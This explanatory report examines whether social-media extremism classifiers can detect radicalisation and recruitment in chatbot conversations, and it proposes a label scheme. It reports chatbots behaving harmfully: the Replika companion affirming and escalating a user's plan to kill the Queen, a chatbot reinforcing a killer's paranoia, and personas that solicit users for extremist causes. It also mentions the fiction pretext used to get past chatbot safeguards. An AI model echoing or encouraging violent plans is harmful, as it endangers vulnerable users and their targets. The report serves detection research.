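# Using social-media extremism classifiers to detect radicalisation and recruitment in chatbot conversations

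## Background: extremism classifiers and chatbot logs

An extremism classifier is a program that uses text, or data about who has links to whom, to estimate how likely an item is to fall into a category such as extremist propaganda or attempted recruitment. Researchers and platforms built most of these programs for forums, microblogs and video sites, where people write to other people. A chatbot log instead records a conversation between one person and a large language model, a system that generates fluent replies by predicting likely next words, and the model may have written most of the text.

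A *source classifier* is one trained on social-media data and not yet adapted to chatbot conversations. *Transfer* means using it on a kind of text it was not trained on. The usual obstacle is *domain shift*, meaning differences between the new data and the training data that can lower accuracy. Few people have tested extremism classifiers on chatbot logs, so many of the arguments for or against transfer rely on inference or on results from related tasks, such as detecting toxic language.

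### Radicalisation and recruitment

Radicalisation is the process by which a person adopts an extremist ideology and, in some cases, comes to support or use violence. Recruitment is an attempt by a person, group or purpose-built system to draw someone into an extremist cause. Either can happen without the other, because many recruitment attempts fail and some people radicalise without contact with a recruiter.

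Not all writers use these terms this way. Neumann (2013), in *The trouble with radicalization*, found no agreed definition and attributed most of the disagreement to whether the process ends at extremist beliefs or extremist behaviour. Government definitions differed in the same way. In 2009, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police described a movement from mainstream beliefs to extremist views, while the British government's definition that year also included joining terrorist groups. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins, whom Neumann quotes, used "radicalisation" only for internalising a set of beliefs and "recruitment" for turning oneself into a weapon of jihad. Jenkins's "recruitment" is a change in the recruit, whereas the definition above refers to something a recruiter does, so two datasets could use the same label for different things. Gurevich and Montgomery (2026), in *Conspiratorial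 misogyny and the radicalization continuum*, still call the dispute over belief and violence largely unresolved.

Researchers also disagree about whether radicalisation happens in stages. The best-known stage model is the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam's "staircase" of 2005. In this model, a person starts on the ground floor with a sense of injustice, looks for ways to remedy it, grows angry at those who seem responsible, comes to see terrorism as justified, joins a group, and finally dehumanises civilians enough to kill them. A person must cross each floor to reach the next. Two analysts at the New York Police Department proposed a similar four-stage sequence in 2007.

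McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, review these models and propose two pyramids in their place. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathisers and those who justify violence, to those who feel a personal duty to commit it. The action pyramid rises from the inert, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists who target civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, going up or down, and being high in one does not imply being high in the other. They estimate that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. This is a rough estimate, based on comparing the tens of thousands of American and British Muslims who told pollsters that suicide bombing can be justified with perhaps hundreds of jihadists, and it should not be applied to other movements as a measured rate. But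 the gap is so wide that the estimate could be well off and it would still be true that most people with radical ideas never act on them. Some people also act without first holding radical ideas. They join violent groups out of love, revenge or a wish for status and adopt the ideology later, if at all.

Researchers still propose stage models. Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, propose one for the age of AI, running from exposure through reinforcement and group integration to violent action. They call the sequence a hypothetical guide and concede that people may cycle between stages or leave altogether, which brings their model fairly close to the pyramids. The evidence favours this looser picture, in which a message can reveal a good deal about its writer's opinions but very little about what the writer will do. A strict sequence would be more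 convenient for anyone building a detector, because a message that showed its writer's current stage would also indicate the next one.

### From labelled examples to a flag

To build a text classifier, coders read a sample of posts and, following written instructions, mark each one positive (it contains recruitment, say) or negative. Software converts each post into numbers, which are word counts in older systems and values computed by a language model in newer ones. Training then adjusts the classifier's internal weights until the positive examples tend to get high scores and the negative ones low scores. Researchers test the classifier on labelled posts that they kept out of training.

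Once trained, the classifier gives any text it receives a score, typically between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a text. Deciding what to do about a flagged text is a separate step, and the response may be a human review, a closed account or nothing.

A classifier trained on posts labelled extremist or non-extremist can learn any pattern that separates the two groups, even one unrelated to extremism. If most of the extremist posts came from one forum, the classifier can separate the groups by recognising that forum's slang. It will then score very well on posts from the same sources but worse on text from elsewhere.

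Three measures describe how well the flags match the truth. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are truly positive (the numbers are invented):

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 955 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, here 15 out of 40, or 37.5 percent. *Recall* is the share of truly positive items that the classifier flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, which Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, gives as twice their product divided by their sum. In this example, F1 is 2 × (0.375 × 0.75) / (0.375 + 0.75) = 0.50. F1 gives false alarms and misses equal weight, which may not suit the people affected by them.

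Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless for something this rare. The classifier in the table scores 97 percent, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98 percent.

Raising the threshold tends to remove false alarms and add misses, as Google explains in its guidance for developers, so precision usually rises as recall falls. Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of all users or conversations that are truly positive, which is 2 percent in the table. If it were 0.2 percent and the classifier made errors at the same rates within each column, precision would drop from 37.5 percent to about 6 percent.

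### What a chatbot log contains

The visible part of a log alternates between *user turns*, each a single message from the person, and *model turns*, each a single reply from the AI model. Some researchers count a message and its reply together as one turn, so their turn numbers are not directly comparable. The log also contains other parts that the user may never see.

The *system prompt* is text that the company, or whoever designed the chatbot's persona, places before the conversation to set the model's role, tone and limits. *Stored memory* is information about the user that the service saves and supplies to the model later. A *session* is a single conversation. A person may have hundreds of sessions in a year, on subjects ranging from tax returns to political grievances.

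The model generates each reply from the system prompt, any stored memory and the conversation so far. Kunst and colleagues note that a model can therefore adapt its persona and answers to a user immediately, without retraining, and that long-term memory increasingly extends this effect. The model can also influence the user, who may adopt a phrase it introduced ten messages earlier. Because each party's words can be shaped by the other's, they are not independent evidence about the party that produced them.

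A message's *framing* is the account it assumes of who is to blame, who is threatened and what should be done. For example, a user who asks why the newspapers are hiding what migrants have done to the town assumes that migrants have done harm and that the newspapers are covering it up. A model turn may challenge the framing by asking what the user has seen or by disputing the premise. It may *echo* the framing by repeating or affirming it without adding anything. Or it may *escalate* the framing by making it more hostile or moving it closer to action, for instance by naming a group that supposedly directs the newspapers. Users can also escalate the framing.

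How much of a chatbot conversation's record a classifier can use depends on who runs the classifier. The company that operates the chatbot holds the whole record, while outside researchers working from copied transcripts may lack the system prompt and the memory, which can change how a reply should be read. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested companion apps with characters configured as friends who were, among other things, "judgement-free", "edgy" and "loyal". Someone who read only the replies could easily mistake the effect of those instructions for the model's ordinary behaviour.

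### Three kinds of chatbot

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle many everyday tasks, so a log from one may contain a single remark about politics among pages of homework. Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Nomi, are built for an ongoing emotional relationship with the user, so they are designed to be warm and agreeable. The distinction between the two is becoming less clear. Dukić and colleagues point out that mainstream assistants have added adjustable personalities and lasting memory, and that many people already treat them as companions.

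The third kind is the purpose-built extremist chatbot, designed or configured to promote an extremist cause. This is the only kind where the model itself fits the definition of a recruiter. Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, has warned of "terrorist chatbots", and Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, examined the basis for his warning. Hall had talked to a persona on Character.AI, a service where users create characters for others to chat with. The persona's creator described it as a senior Islamic State commander, and it tried to recruit Hall. Allen tried a character modelled on the fascist philosopher Julius Evola, which recommended an Australian neo-Nazi network as a place to start.

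Neither persona is strong evidence about terrorists. Hall's appears to have been satire or provocation, and Allen found no evidence that committed extremists had made either one. Users would also have to search for such a character. Arya, the chatbot of the far-right social network Gab, is a clearer example of an extremist chatbot, since a company offers it openly and it produces conspiracy theories and antisemitic tirades. In December 2025, Allen concluded that terrorist chatbots were technically feasible but still largely hypothetical. A product's name doesn't reliably indicate what kind of chatbot a user is talking to, because a mainstream companion service can host an extremist persona alongside harmless characters such as a cartoon princess.

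### A conversation without an audience

Some readers of a social-media post reply to it, share it or follow its author, and a classifier can use data from these actions alongside the post's text. In a chatbot conversation, only the chatbot responds, so there are no objections or signs of approval from other users for a classifier to use.

Most commentary focuses on the absence of other people who might object in a chatbot conversation. Dukić and colleagues use the term "social moderation" for the corrective influence of other people's disagreement and norms, and warn that private exchanges with a model may lack it. Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against extremist content online, makes much the same point in GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026), saying that chatbots have fewer checks and balances than other platforms.

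Chatbot conversations differ from forum discussions in having a single respondent and no audience, but the difference is easy to overstate. Newcomers to an extremist forum are unlikely to meet healthy disagreement there, and McCauley and Moskalenko list the drift of like-minded groups towards extremes among the mechanisms of radicalisation. A chatbot user isn't exposed to that group pressure. Human recruiters have also long used private one-to-one messages. Chatbots can raise objections too, as mainstream models often did in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests. In what they present as a theoretical proposal, Kunst and colleagues argue that artificial companions could come to supply the validation and certainty that people now get from a group, which would make the lack of an audience less important than it seems.

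Chatbot conversations are private from other users and the police, but the company that runs the service can usually see them. Largely for that reason, monitoring became a public question in 2026, after reports that OpenAI had flagged the account of the Tumbler Ridge school shooter in Canada months before the attack. In *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) uses the case to argue for monitoring how conversations develop, and he has built a system that does this. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in October 2026, reports at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It counts plots in which AI was used, though, and a plotter who asks a chatbot about explosives may have radicalised elsewhere.

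### What a successful transfer would have to show

A classifier that performs well on social-media posts may still perform badly on chatbot logs. Showing that it works would require, at minimum, a test on real or realistic chatbot conversations that several people have labelled independently, using a definition that specifies whether a positive is an opinion, a recruitment attempt or a step towards violence. The testers would need to report precision and recall separately, at a threshold fixed in advance and on data where positives are about as common as in actual use. Ofcom (2024) asks researchers who use hate-speech classifiers to publish how well the tool performed and how it compares with the alternatives. For chatbot logs, the obvious alternative is a *language-model judge*, a language model that is given a written rubric and labels each message or conversation. If the judge performs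 better at an acceptable cost, there is little reason to use the social-media classifier.

The test would also have to establish whether the user's words or the model's triggered the flag. A classifier that reads the log as one block of text could mark a user as an extremist because the model repeated a conspiracy theory to rebut it. The negative examples should include the people whose vocabulary alone is most likely to get them wrongly flagged, such as students writing essays on fascism, novelists, content moderators, and parents worried about a son. Since a person's views may shift over weeks, the tool would have to assess users across sessions as well as message by message. Even a classifier that passed all these tests might be unable to identify the few users who will turn to violence.

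## Deciding what to detect when there may be no recruiter

A recruitment classifier built for social media is meant to detect one person trying to win over others. In a chatbot log, the user might be a recruiter, a possible recruit or neither, and the chatbot may just be agreeing with whatever the user typed. A single "recruitment" label would combine at least four different things, and a tool that detects one of them well could be useless for the rest.

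### Four targets

*Hardening* happens when a user's beliefs become more extreme in dialogue with an ordinary model that nobody set up to promote a cause. In *You Talkin’ to Me?*, Allen (2025) suggests that this may be a more likely problem in the near term than purpose-built recruiters. He compares it with John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan after becoming obsessed with the film *Taxi Driver*. Unlike a film, a chatbot adapts to its user and can go on agreeing over many sessions. The mechanism is plausible, but Allen finds only two possible cases with a political side. The first involves Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle. The second involves a 17-year-old in France who allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare a jihadist attack. He says that it helped to radicalise him, though as a defendant he has an obvious motive to say so.

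A *configured recruiter* is a purpose-built extremist chatbot, such as the Character.AI personas that Jonathan Hall and Allen tried. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) also mentions a theory that such a chatbot could give users questionnaires and pass promising candidates to a human. The user is the target of a configured recruiter, so a tool that flags only users would flag the wrong party.

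*Recruitment drafting* is when a human recruiter uses a model to write material that other people will read elsewhere. The best evidence is about images rather than text. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) describes how Salafi-jihadist propagandists largely kept gore and human faces out of their AI-generated images, while the extreme right generated an image of the Christchurch attacker on a child's pink bike. A request for either kind of image might contain no hostile words. Recruiters who want text could well phrase their requests just as blandly, though this is an inference from the evidence on images.

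*Operational help* means assistance with an attack, such as choosing a target or building a weapon. Of the things a classifier could detect, operational help has the firmest evidence. Besides the plots it has counted, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) cites Cambridge University researchers' interviews with Boko Haram militants who use chatbots to make their explosives more powerful. But a detector trained on requests for such help could miss everyone whose beliefs are still changing. A curt technical question could also get past a detector of extremist beliefs.

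### People who sound alike

Many people write about extremism without holding extremist views, and others are just angry. The user turns below are invented.

| Who is writing | User turn | Label it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| User whose beliefs are hardening | "You were right about them last week. They deserve whatever happens to them." | Endorsement. Only earlier sessions can show hardening. |
| Target of a configured recruiter | "I read the page you sent. What would the brotherhood want me to do next?" | Cannot tell for the user. The model's invitation is the positive. |
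| Human recruiter | "Make this invitation friendlier to lonely teenagers, and leave the movement's name until the end." | Recruitment drafting, if earlier turns show that the movement is extremist |
| User planning an attack | "How do I get a knife past the guards at Friday's rally?" | Operational request |
| Researcher | "Summarise how this manifesto justifies killing civilians." | Topic only |
| Journalist | "What should I ask a man who used to recruit for a neo-Nazi group?" | Topic only |
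| Novelist | "Write the scene where the captain talks Danny into joining the militia." | Topic only |
| Content moderator | "Does this break our rule on praising attackers? 'He did what the rest of you only talk about.'" | Topic only. The quoted words are someone else's. |
| Former extremist | "I used to believe every word of this. Why do I still miss them?" | Topic only |
| Person venting | "The council has given our flats to outsiders again. I'm sick of the lot of them." | Grievance |

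A classifier that relies on vocabulary may well score the moderator higher than the recruiter, because the moderator quotes praise for an attacker while the recruiter asks for a friendlier tone.

The novelist is the hardest look-alike to handle because anyone can claim to be writing a novel, and ICCT reports that terrorists share tips on getting round chatbots' safeguards. A coder can't verify the claim but can check what the model wrote. If the reply is a scene in which a character gives in to a recruiter, it is fiction. If it has no characters, addresses "you" and leaves a space for contact details, someone could use it as a real recruitment appeal. In that case, the coder can label the user's turn "topic only" and the model's turn positive.

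Allen adds a group that most lists leave out, true-crime enthusiasts. Thousands of people have chatted with personas modelled on serial killers and school shooters, and he sees no reason to think that this generally leads to violence. He also quotes Matt Kriner of the Institute for Countering Digital Extremism, who says that would-be attackers have made chatbots of the Columbine killers. The choice of persona is therefore weak evidence of a user's intent, and the labels should depend on what the user writes to it.

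### The Windsor Castle case

On Christmas Day 2021 a police officer found Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives the fullest account of what Chail and his Replika companion, "Sarai", had written to each other. The remarks are direct evidence from a real chatbot log, but they include only extracts and cover a single case.

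Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, so he had a motive, a target and a weapon before he first messaged Sarai.

On 11 December Chail told the chatbot he would probably die, and it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. According to Hall, the chatbot replied "That's very wise", and then "I know that you are very well trained". On 22 December Chail asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and the chatbot reassured him that this would be all right. Two days later he said he would die the next day. The chatbot answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

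These replies need different labels. The one on 11 December challenges him, and "That's very wise" is an echo. The remark about his training is harder to classify. It adds nothing about who is to blame, but it encourages him to think he can carry out the killing, so escalation seems the better label. The reassurance about going early is clearly escalation.

The psychiatrists disagreed about Chail's diagnosis but largely agreed about the chatbot. Dr Brown, who thought Chail had been psychotic, said his loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, did not think Chail had been psychotic but agreed that the chatbot's supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. The judge, Hilliard, found that Chail was psychotic by 25 December, perhaps from as early as September. He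 also found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill, and that his responsibility was still significant. He sentenced Chail to nine years' custody, to begin in a secure hospital, and did not rule on how much difference the chatbot had made.

"Recruiter" is a poor description of Sarai. A recruiter supplies the cause, but Chail brought his own grievance over the massacre, his target and a *Star Wars* identity as "Darth Chailus". The chatbot approved, and it offered the prospect of company after death, which he later called quite a big motive. It also helped stop him. Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this.

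"Hardening" doesn't fit well either, since he arrived with the plan already made. The log shows reinforcement, but it may not show all of it. Chail said that figures he thought of as angels, including Sarai, had encouraged him, and a classifier could not detect encouragement he heard outside the app.

It is also debatable whether he had an extremist ideology. He pleaded guilty under the Treason Act, not terrorism law, and Hall calls the case "terrorism-adjacent". Some chatbot-linked violence has no ideological motive. Allen describes Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother believing that she was spying on him. His chatbot had allegedly reinforced that belief. A label scheme therefore needs a category for violent intent that doesn't depend on ideology.

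### Hall's argument about terrorist chatbots

Hall is more broadly concerned about a gap in the law. He compares generative AI to a "wicked child", able to do harm but too young to be held responsible, and then looks for a person who could be held responsible instead.

He starts with what he calls a closed loop, in which one person talks privately to a chatbot. The chatbot can't commit an offence. The user doesn't commit one by urging it to support terrorism, because the law only prohibits encouraging people and nobody else sees the output. The user can commit an offence if the conversation amounts to preparing an attack or leaves them with instructional material. The Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to encourage or assist someone else's crime, but a closed loop usually contains no crime for the chatbot's maker to encourage or assist. On this reasoning, a person could build a chatbot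 specifically to radicalise lonely people without committing a terrorism offence.

Hall proposes an offence of making or supplying the tool, modelled on the existing one for hacking tools. Prosecutors would not have to prove any link to a particular user. He doubts that they could often prove that someone had designed a chatbot to produce terrorist content, which the law defines narrowly, so he would aim the offence at programs designed to stir up hatred over race, religion or sexuality. The Home Secretary agreed in *Response to the 2023 annual report* (Mahmood, 2025) to include his recommendation in the government's wider work on AI legislation.

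Many of the objections come from Hall himself. He knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalisation, and of only one case, Chail's, in which a chatbot had discussed an attack plan. He concedes that generative AI may be just another technology that terrorists exploit, like vans. Much harmful content has no violent result, and people are not usually liable for what an audience member does. Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper at Finsbury Park Mosque in 2017, was obsessed with a BBC documentary, and nobody thinks the BBC should have been prosecuted. A badly drafted offence could also catch satirists. Allen objects to Hall's suggestion that the popularity of sex chatbots is a warning about terrorist ones. He considers the two phenomena distinct and thinks criminals' own models, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, are better support for the warning.

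Hall answers that the internet changed terrorism years before Parliament reacted. That is a fair reason to plan a law, but not evidence that terrorist chatbots are recruiting anyone. The plots made public since he wrote mostly involve operational help, which he says existing law already covers broadly. A tool offence would also not address hardening, because in those cases nobody designed the chatbot to radicalise its user.

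His argument shows that labels for radicalisation can't be borrowed from UK terrorism law, because a person could radicalise over hundreds of messages without either party breaking that law. The proposed offence wouldn't supply a label either, because it depends on what the chatbot's maker intended. A system prompt may reveal that intent, but a transcript of the replies usually won't.

### What to label, and whom

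Coders can label a single message, a pair of adjacent turns, a whole conversation, or an account with all its sessions. Single messages are quick to label and most resemble the posts that source classifiers were trained on. But a coder can't interpret a reply such as "Yes, that's what I've been thinking" without reading the message before it.

A pair of turns supplies that context. If the model's turn comes second, the pair shows whether the model challenged, echoed or escalated the user's framing. If the user's turn comes second, the pair shows whether the user took up something the model had introduced. Such uptake is about as close as a log comes to showing influence, but the user might have been about to say the same thing anyway.

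Labelling whole conversations can capture a recruiter who chats about football for twenty turns before mentioning a cause. It would be too crude for Chail's log, where the same chatbot told him to live and reassured him about going early. Detecting hardening often requires labelling the whole account, which is the most intrusive choice because someone or something has to read months of a person's private conversations to assign one label. The choice of unit also affects the statistics, because a thousand flagged messages could come from a thousand people or from one.

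Coders must also choose whose turns to label. Labelling only the user's turns makes sense for violent intent, but it puts users under suspicion when a chatbot has been configured to recruit them. If coders label only the model's turns, they can find bad replies without accusing anyone, but they will miss a user who announces an attack and gets a proper refusal. A single label for the whole exchange hides who contributed what. It is safer to label each party's turns separately and combine the labels afterwards. Chail's message of 17 December would then be labelled as violent intent and the chatbot's reply as escalation, which is much more informative than labelling the exchange an "extremist conversation".

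### A label scheme

The scheme below is a proposal based on these cases, and nobody has tested it on real logs. Coders read the preceding turns before they label a turn. They can give it several labels, or "none" or "cannot tell". They attribute quoted words to the person quoted, and never infer a user's views from the model's words. Endorsement and hardening count as signs of radicalisation, while recruitment drafting, solicitation and the configured recruiter count towards recruitment. Violent intent and operational requests need their own count, because neither requires an ideology.

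| Unit | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| User turn | Topic only | The user studies, reports, quotes or fictionalises extremism without adopting it |
| User turn | Grievance | The user is angry or blames someone, but does not approve of harming a group or of violence for a cause |
| User turn | Endorsement | The user presents as their own view that a group deserves harm or fewer rights, or that violence for a cause is justified |
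| User turn | Recruitment drafting | The user asks for material to draw other people into an extremist cause |
| User turn | Violent intent | The user says they mean to hurt someone, for any reason |
| User turn | Operational request | The user asks for help with the target, weapon, method or concealment of an attack |
| Model turn | Challenge | The model disputes or questions the framing, or refuses a harmful request |
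| Model turn | Neutral | The model neither supports nor disputes the framing |
| Model turn | Echo | The model repeats or affirms the framing without adding to it |
| Model turn | Escalation | The model makes the framing more hostile or moves it closer to action |
| Model turn | Solicitation | The model invites the user to join or serve an extremist cause |
| Model turn | Assistance | The model supplies usable recruitment material or operational help |
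| Conversation or account | Hardening | Later user turns endorse something more extreme than earlier ones did; coders note who introduced it |
| Conversation or account | Configured recruiter | The system prompt or persona description tells the model to draw users into an extremist cause; without either, coders enter "cannot tell" |

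## What the social-media classifiers measure and how well they work there

Most of the social-media classifiers make crude distinctions, such as whether an account resembles those that Twitter suspended for supporting Islamic State (ISIS), or whether a post reads like others from a neo-Nazi forum. Few apply labels as specific as "endorsement" or "solicitation". The classifiers' published scores are often high, but all of the scores below were measured on social media or published quotations, so any conclusion about chatbot conversations is an inference.

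### How posts and accounts become numbers

The oldest text features are word counts. Software lists the distinct words in the training posts, often cuts them to their stems so that "fights" and "fighting" count together, and records how often each appears in a given post. Very common words are poor clues, so developers usually give rarer words more weight. In a standard scheme called tf-idf, a word that appears *f* times in a post gets the value *f* × log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of training posts and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every training post gets zero. Word counts ignore order, so "the migrants attacked the police" and "the police attacked the migrants" get identical values. Slang counts like any other word, but if its users change the spelling, the software no longer matches it to the listed word.

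Psychological word lists group words under headings such as anger or religion. A ten-word post with two words from the anger list scores 20 percent for anger. *Predicting online extremism, content adopters, and interaction reciprocity* (Ferrara, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Vergani and Bliuc applied one such set of lists to the first 11 issues of the ISIS magazine *Dabiq* and found a growing concern with women. The lists can show which themes are frequent in a text, but a post by someone furious at ISIS may score as high for anger as a post by someone furious on its behalf.

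A sentence embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from a passage. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Software usually compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying the Extremes*, used this to approximate a personality test. They measured each post's similarity to 89 statements from questionnaires on traits such as authoritarianism and violent intentions. They then used factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, to reduce the 89 scores to 11 traits.

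A person can write something that resembles a statement without agreeing with it. In one false positive the researchers describe, a woman wrote that if she ever had a job dealing with people, she would treat "below-average people" like herself better. Their method gave her a high score for being "cold and calculating".

The remaining features describe what an account does and whom it deals with. These examples come from the 52 that Ferrara and colleagues computed for each Twitter account:

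| Feature family | What the software records |
|---|---|
| Network ties | Average, lowest and highest follower counts among the people who retweet or mention the account |
| Sharing and replies | Share of the account's tweets that are retweets; how often it mentions other users |
| Timing | Tweets per day; average, shortest and longest gap between tweets |
| Profile data | Numbers of followers and of accounts followed; length of the username; links in the profile |

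All 52 features can be computed without interpreting what a tweet means, so they need little computing power and can be used in any language. However, an account that posts constantly in support of ISIS could look much like one that posts constantly against it.

### Recruitment posts on a jihadist forum

Ferrara and colleagues credit Scanlon and Gerber with the first method for detecting online recruitment, in 2014. Scanlon and Gerber used posts from the English-language forum of the Ansar AlJihad Network, an invitation-only jihadist site. Two judges read 192 posts and marked those that tried to recruit, radicalise or persuade someone to aid a violent movement. They agreed on 93 percent of the posts. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.70, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. One judge then labelled another 100 posts. About 13 percent of the 292 posts, fewer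 than 40, contained recruitment.

Scanlon and Gerber trained several kinds of classifier on weighted word counts. They tested them by cross-validation, dividing the labelled posts into ten parts and using each part in turn as the test set while training on the other nine. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive higher than a randomly chosen negative, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Their best classifier, a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes, reached 0.89. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats each word as independent evidence, reached 0.63.

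This study is unusually relevant to recruitment because its negative examples came from the same jihadist forum as its positives. A classifier therefore couldn't succeed just by recognising jihadist talk, though it could still succeed by recognising topics in the news. When Scanlon and Gerber inspected one of their better models, none of its ten most heavily weighted words had much to do with recruiting. The list prominently featured words about the conflicts in Nigeria and Somalia, which forum members were discussing at the time. "Recruit" and "join" were so common on the forum that they probably did little to distinguish recruitment posts from others. The researchers expected the model to do worse on posts from other periods.

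### Pro-ISIS accounts on Twitter

Two Twitter studies from 2016 looked for supporters rather than recruiters. In *Mining Pro-ISIS Radicalisation Signals from Social Media Users*, Rowe and Saif (2016) examined 154,000 users in Europe and found 727 who showed signs of pro-ISIS behaviour, or about one in 212. According to Lancaster University (2016), where Rowe worked, users counted as using pro-ISIS language if they used words from a prepared list more than five times. The researchers also looked for users who shared incitement material from known pro-ISIS accounts or from accounts suspended for supporting the group.

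They found that users' language changed sharply around the time these signs appeared, and that users tended to pick up pro-ISIS terms from people with whom they shared many connections. The change in language partly results from the method, since adopting new words is one of the signs. The finding about shared connections is more informative, though people with similar connections may also follow the same news. Most of the 727 first showed the signs in the summer of 2014, when ISIS was publishing beheading videos and the media were covering them heavily, so some may have been reacting to the news.

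Ferrara and colleagues had many more positives, with 25,538 accounts that Twitter suspended between January and June 2015. Volunteers in the Lucky Troll Club, a project that drew on people with expertise in Arabic, had reported accounts that seemed to support ISIS, and Twitter reviewed the reports. The researchers compared the suspended accounts with 25,000 randomly chosen followers of such accounts. Their better model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. With data from all six months mixed together, it reached a precision of 0.86, a recall of 0.89 and an AUC of 0.87.

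When the researchers trained the model on earlier months and tested it on later ones, the most useful features were the number of tweets and the average numbers of hashtags and retweets. In their sample of Twitter traffic, the suspended accounts posted about 3.4 million tweets, or roughly 130 each, while the followers posted 29.2 million, or nearly 1,170 each. These totals cast doubt on the researchers' suggestion that extremists may simply be more active than other users. An account can't tweet once Twitter has suspended it, so the model may partly have been detecting the effects of suspension.

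Suspension is an imperfect stand-in for extremism. Someone had to notice an account before reporting it, so quiet supporters are probably missing from the positives. Some of them may be among the followers, who count as negatives.

In the same study, the researchers also tried to predict which of the followers would retweet an ISIS account, a harder task that is closer to detecting people as they are drawn in. A random forest trained on January to May and tested on June reached an AUC of 0.80 and caught 81 percent of those who did. Its precision was 0.07, so 93 out of every 100 flags were wrong. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how rare the positives are. Predicting who would reply to an ISIS account that contacted them was harder still, with a best AUC of 0.73. Retweets and replies don't necessarily show support, since either can express disgust.

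### Movement between YouTube channels

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) studied change over a much longer period but did not build a message classifier. They sorted 349 channels into mainstream media and three political groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was academics and podcasters who discussed controversial subjects, the "Alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the "Alt-right" promoted them openly. They then collected 72 million comments and tracked where the same users commented from year to year.

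Among users the researchers could track who had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos in 2017, about 12 percent later commented on Alt-right videos. The figure was under 5 percent for users who had commented only on mainstream media channels. About 40 percent of the people commenting on Alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos.

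That is good evidence of movement between audiences but weaker evidence of changing beliefs, because the extremism label belongs to the channel and someone who comments to object counts the same as a convert. It also doesn't establish what caused the movement. The researchers examined YouTube's recommendations without logging in, so they couldn't see what the site recommended to particular users. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022) describes later audits of the recommendation algorithm as reaching mixed conclusions. For detection, the study shows that an account's history can reveal a change that no single comment would.

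### Newer classifiers

More recent systems mostly use language models instead of word counts. In *FASCIST-O-METER*, Garrido Veliz, Semmann and colleagues (2025) built one to detect neo-fascist posts. They drew 1,000 posts at random from the archives of two extremist forums, Iron March and Stormfront, and had three crowd workers label each post using guidelines prepared with political scientists. Of these posts, 611 were labelled neo-fascist. They set aside about 100 posts for the final test.

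OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a model now several generations old, did best. Given a few worked examples but no further training, it reached an F1 of 0.87, with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.91. The best of the small models that the researchers trained themselves, originally a detector of homophobic posts, reached 0.84. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that labelled every post neo-fascist would have an F1 of about 0.76. The two models differed in accuracy by only three percentage points, or about three posts in a test of this size, which could easily be chance. Some models wrongly flagged many posts. Google's Gemma 2, for example, caught 97 percent of the neo-fascist posts, but its precision was only 0.74.

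Since all the posts came from extremist forums, the test shows how well a model separates neo-fascist posts from other posts on those forums, but not how often it would flag people who have never visited them. The labels are also not fully reliable. The guidelines list disdain for taxes and public institutions as a neo-fascist talking point, and although a post also had to fit the general definition, a hurried worker could apply that broadly. When the researchers reviewed the errors, they found mislabelled posts and a slight bias towards the word "white".

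*Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (Lane, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system from the British defence company QinetiQ detected extremism 81 percent of the time and terrorism 97 percent of the time. The paper appeared in 2025 but has a copyright date of 2020–2021, so the system is older than the publication date suggests. The researchers collected 839 quotations by 48 people from Wikiquote, a public collection of sayings by notable people. Three members of one team labelled 681 quotations as centrist, 130 as extremist and 28 as terrorist. Software turned each quotation into an embedding of 512 numbers, and a support vector machine classified the embeddings.

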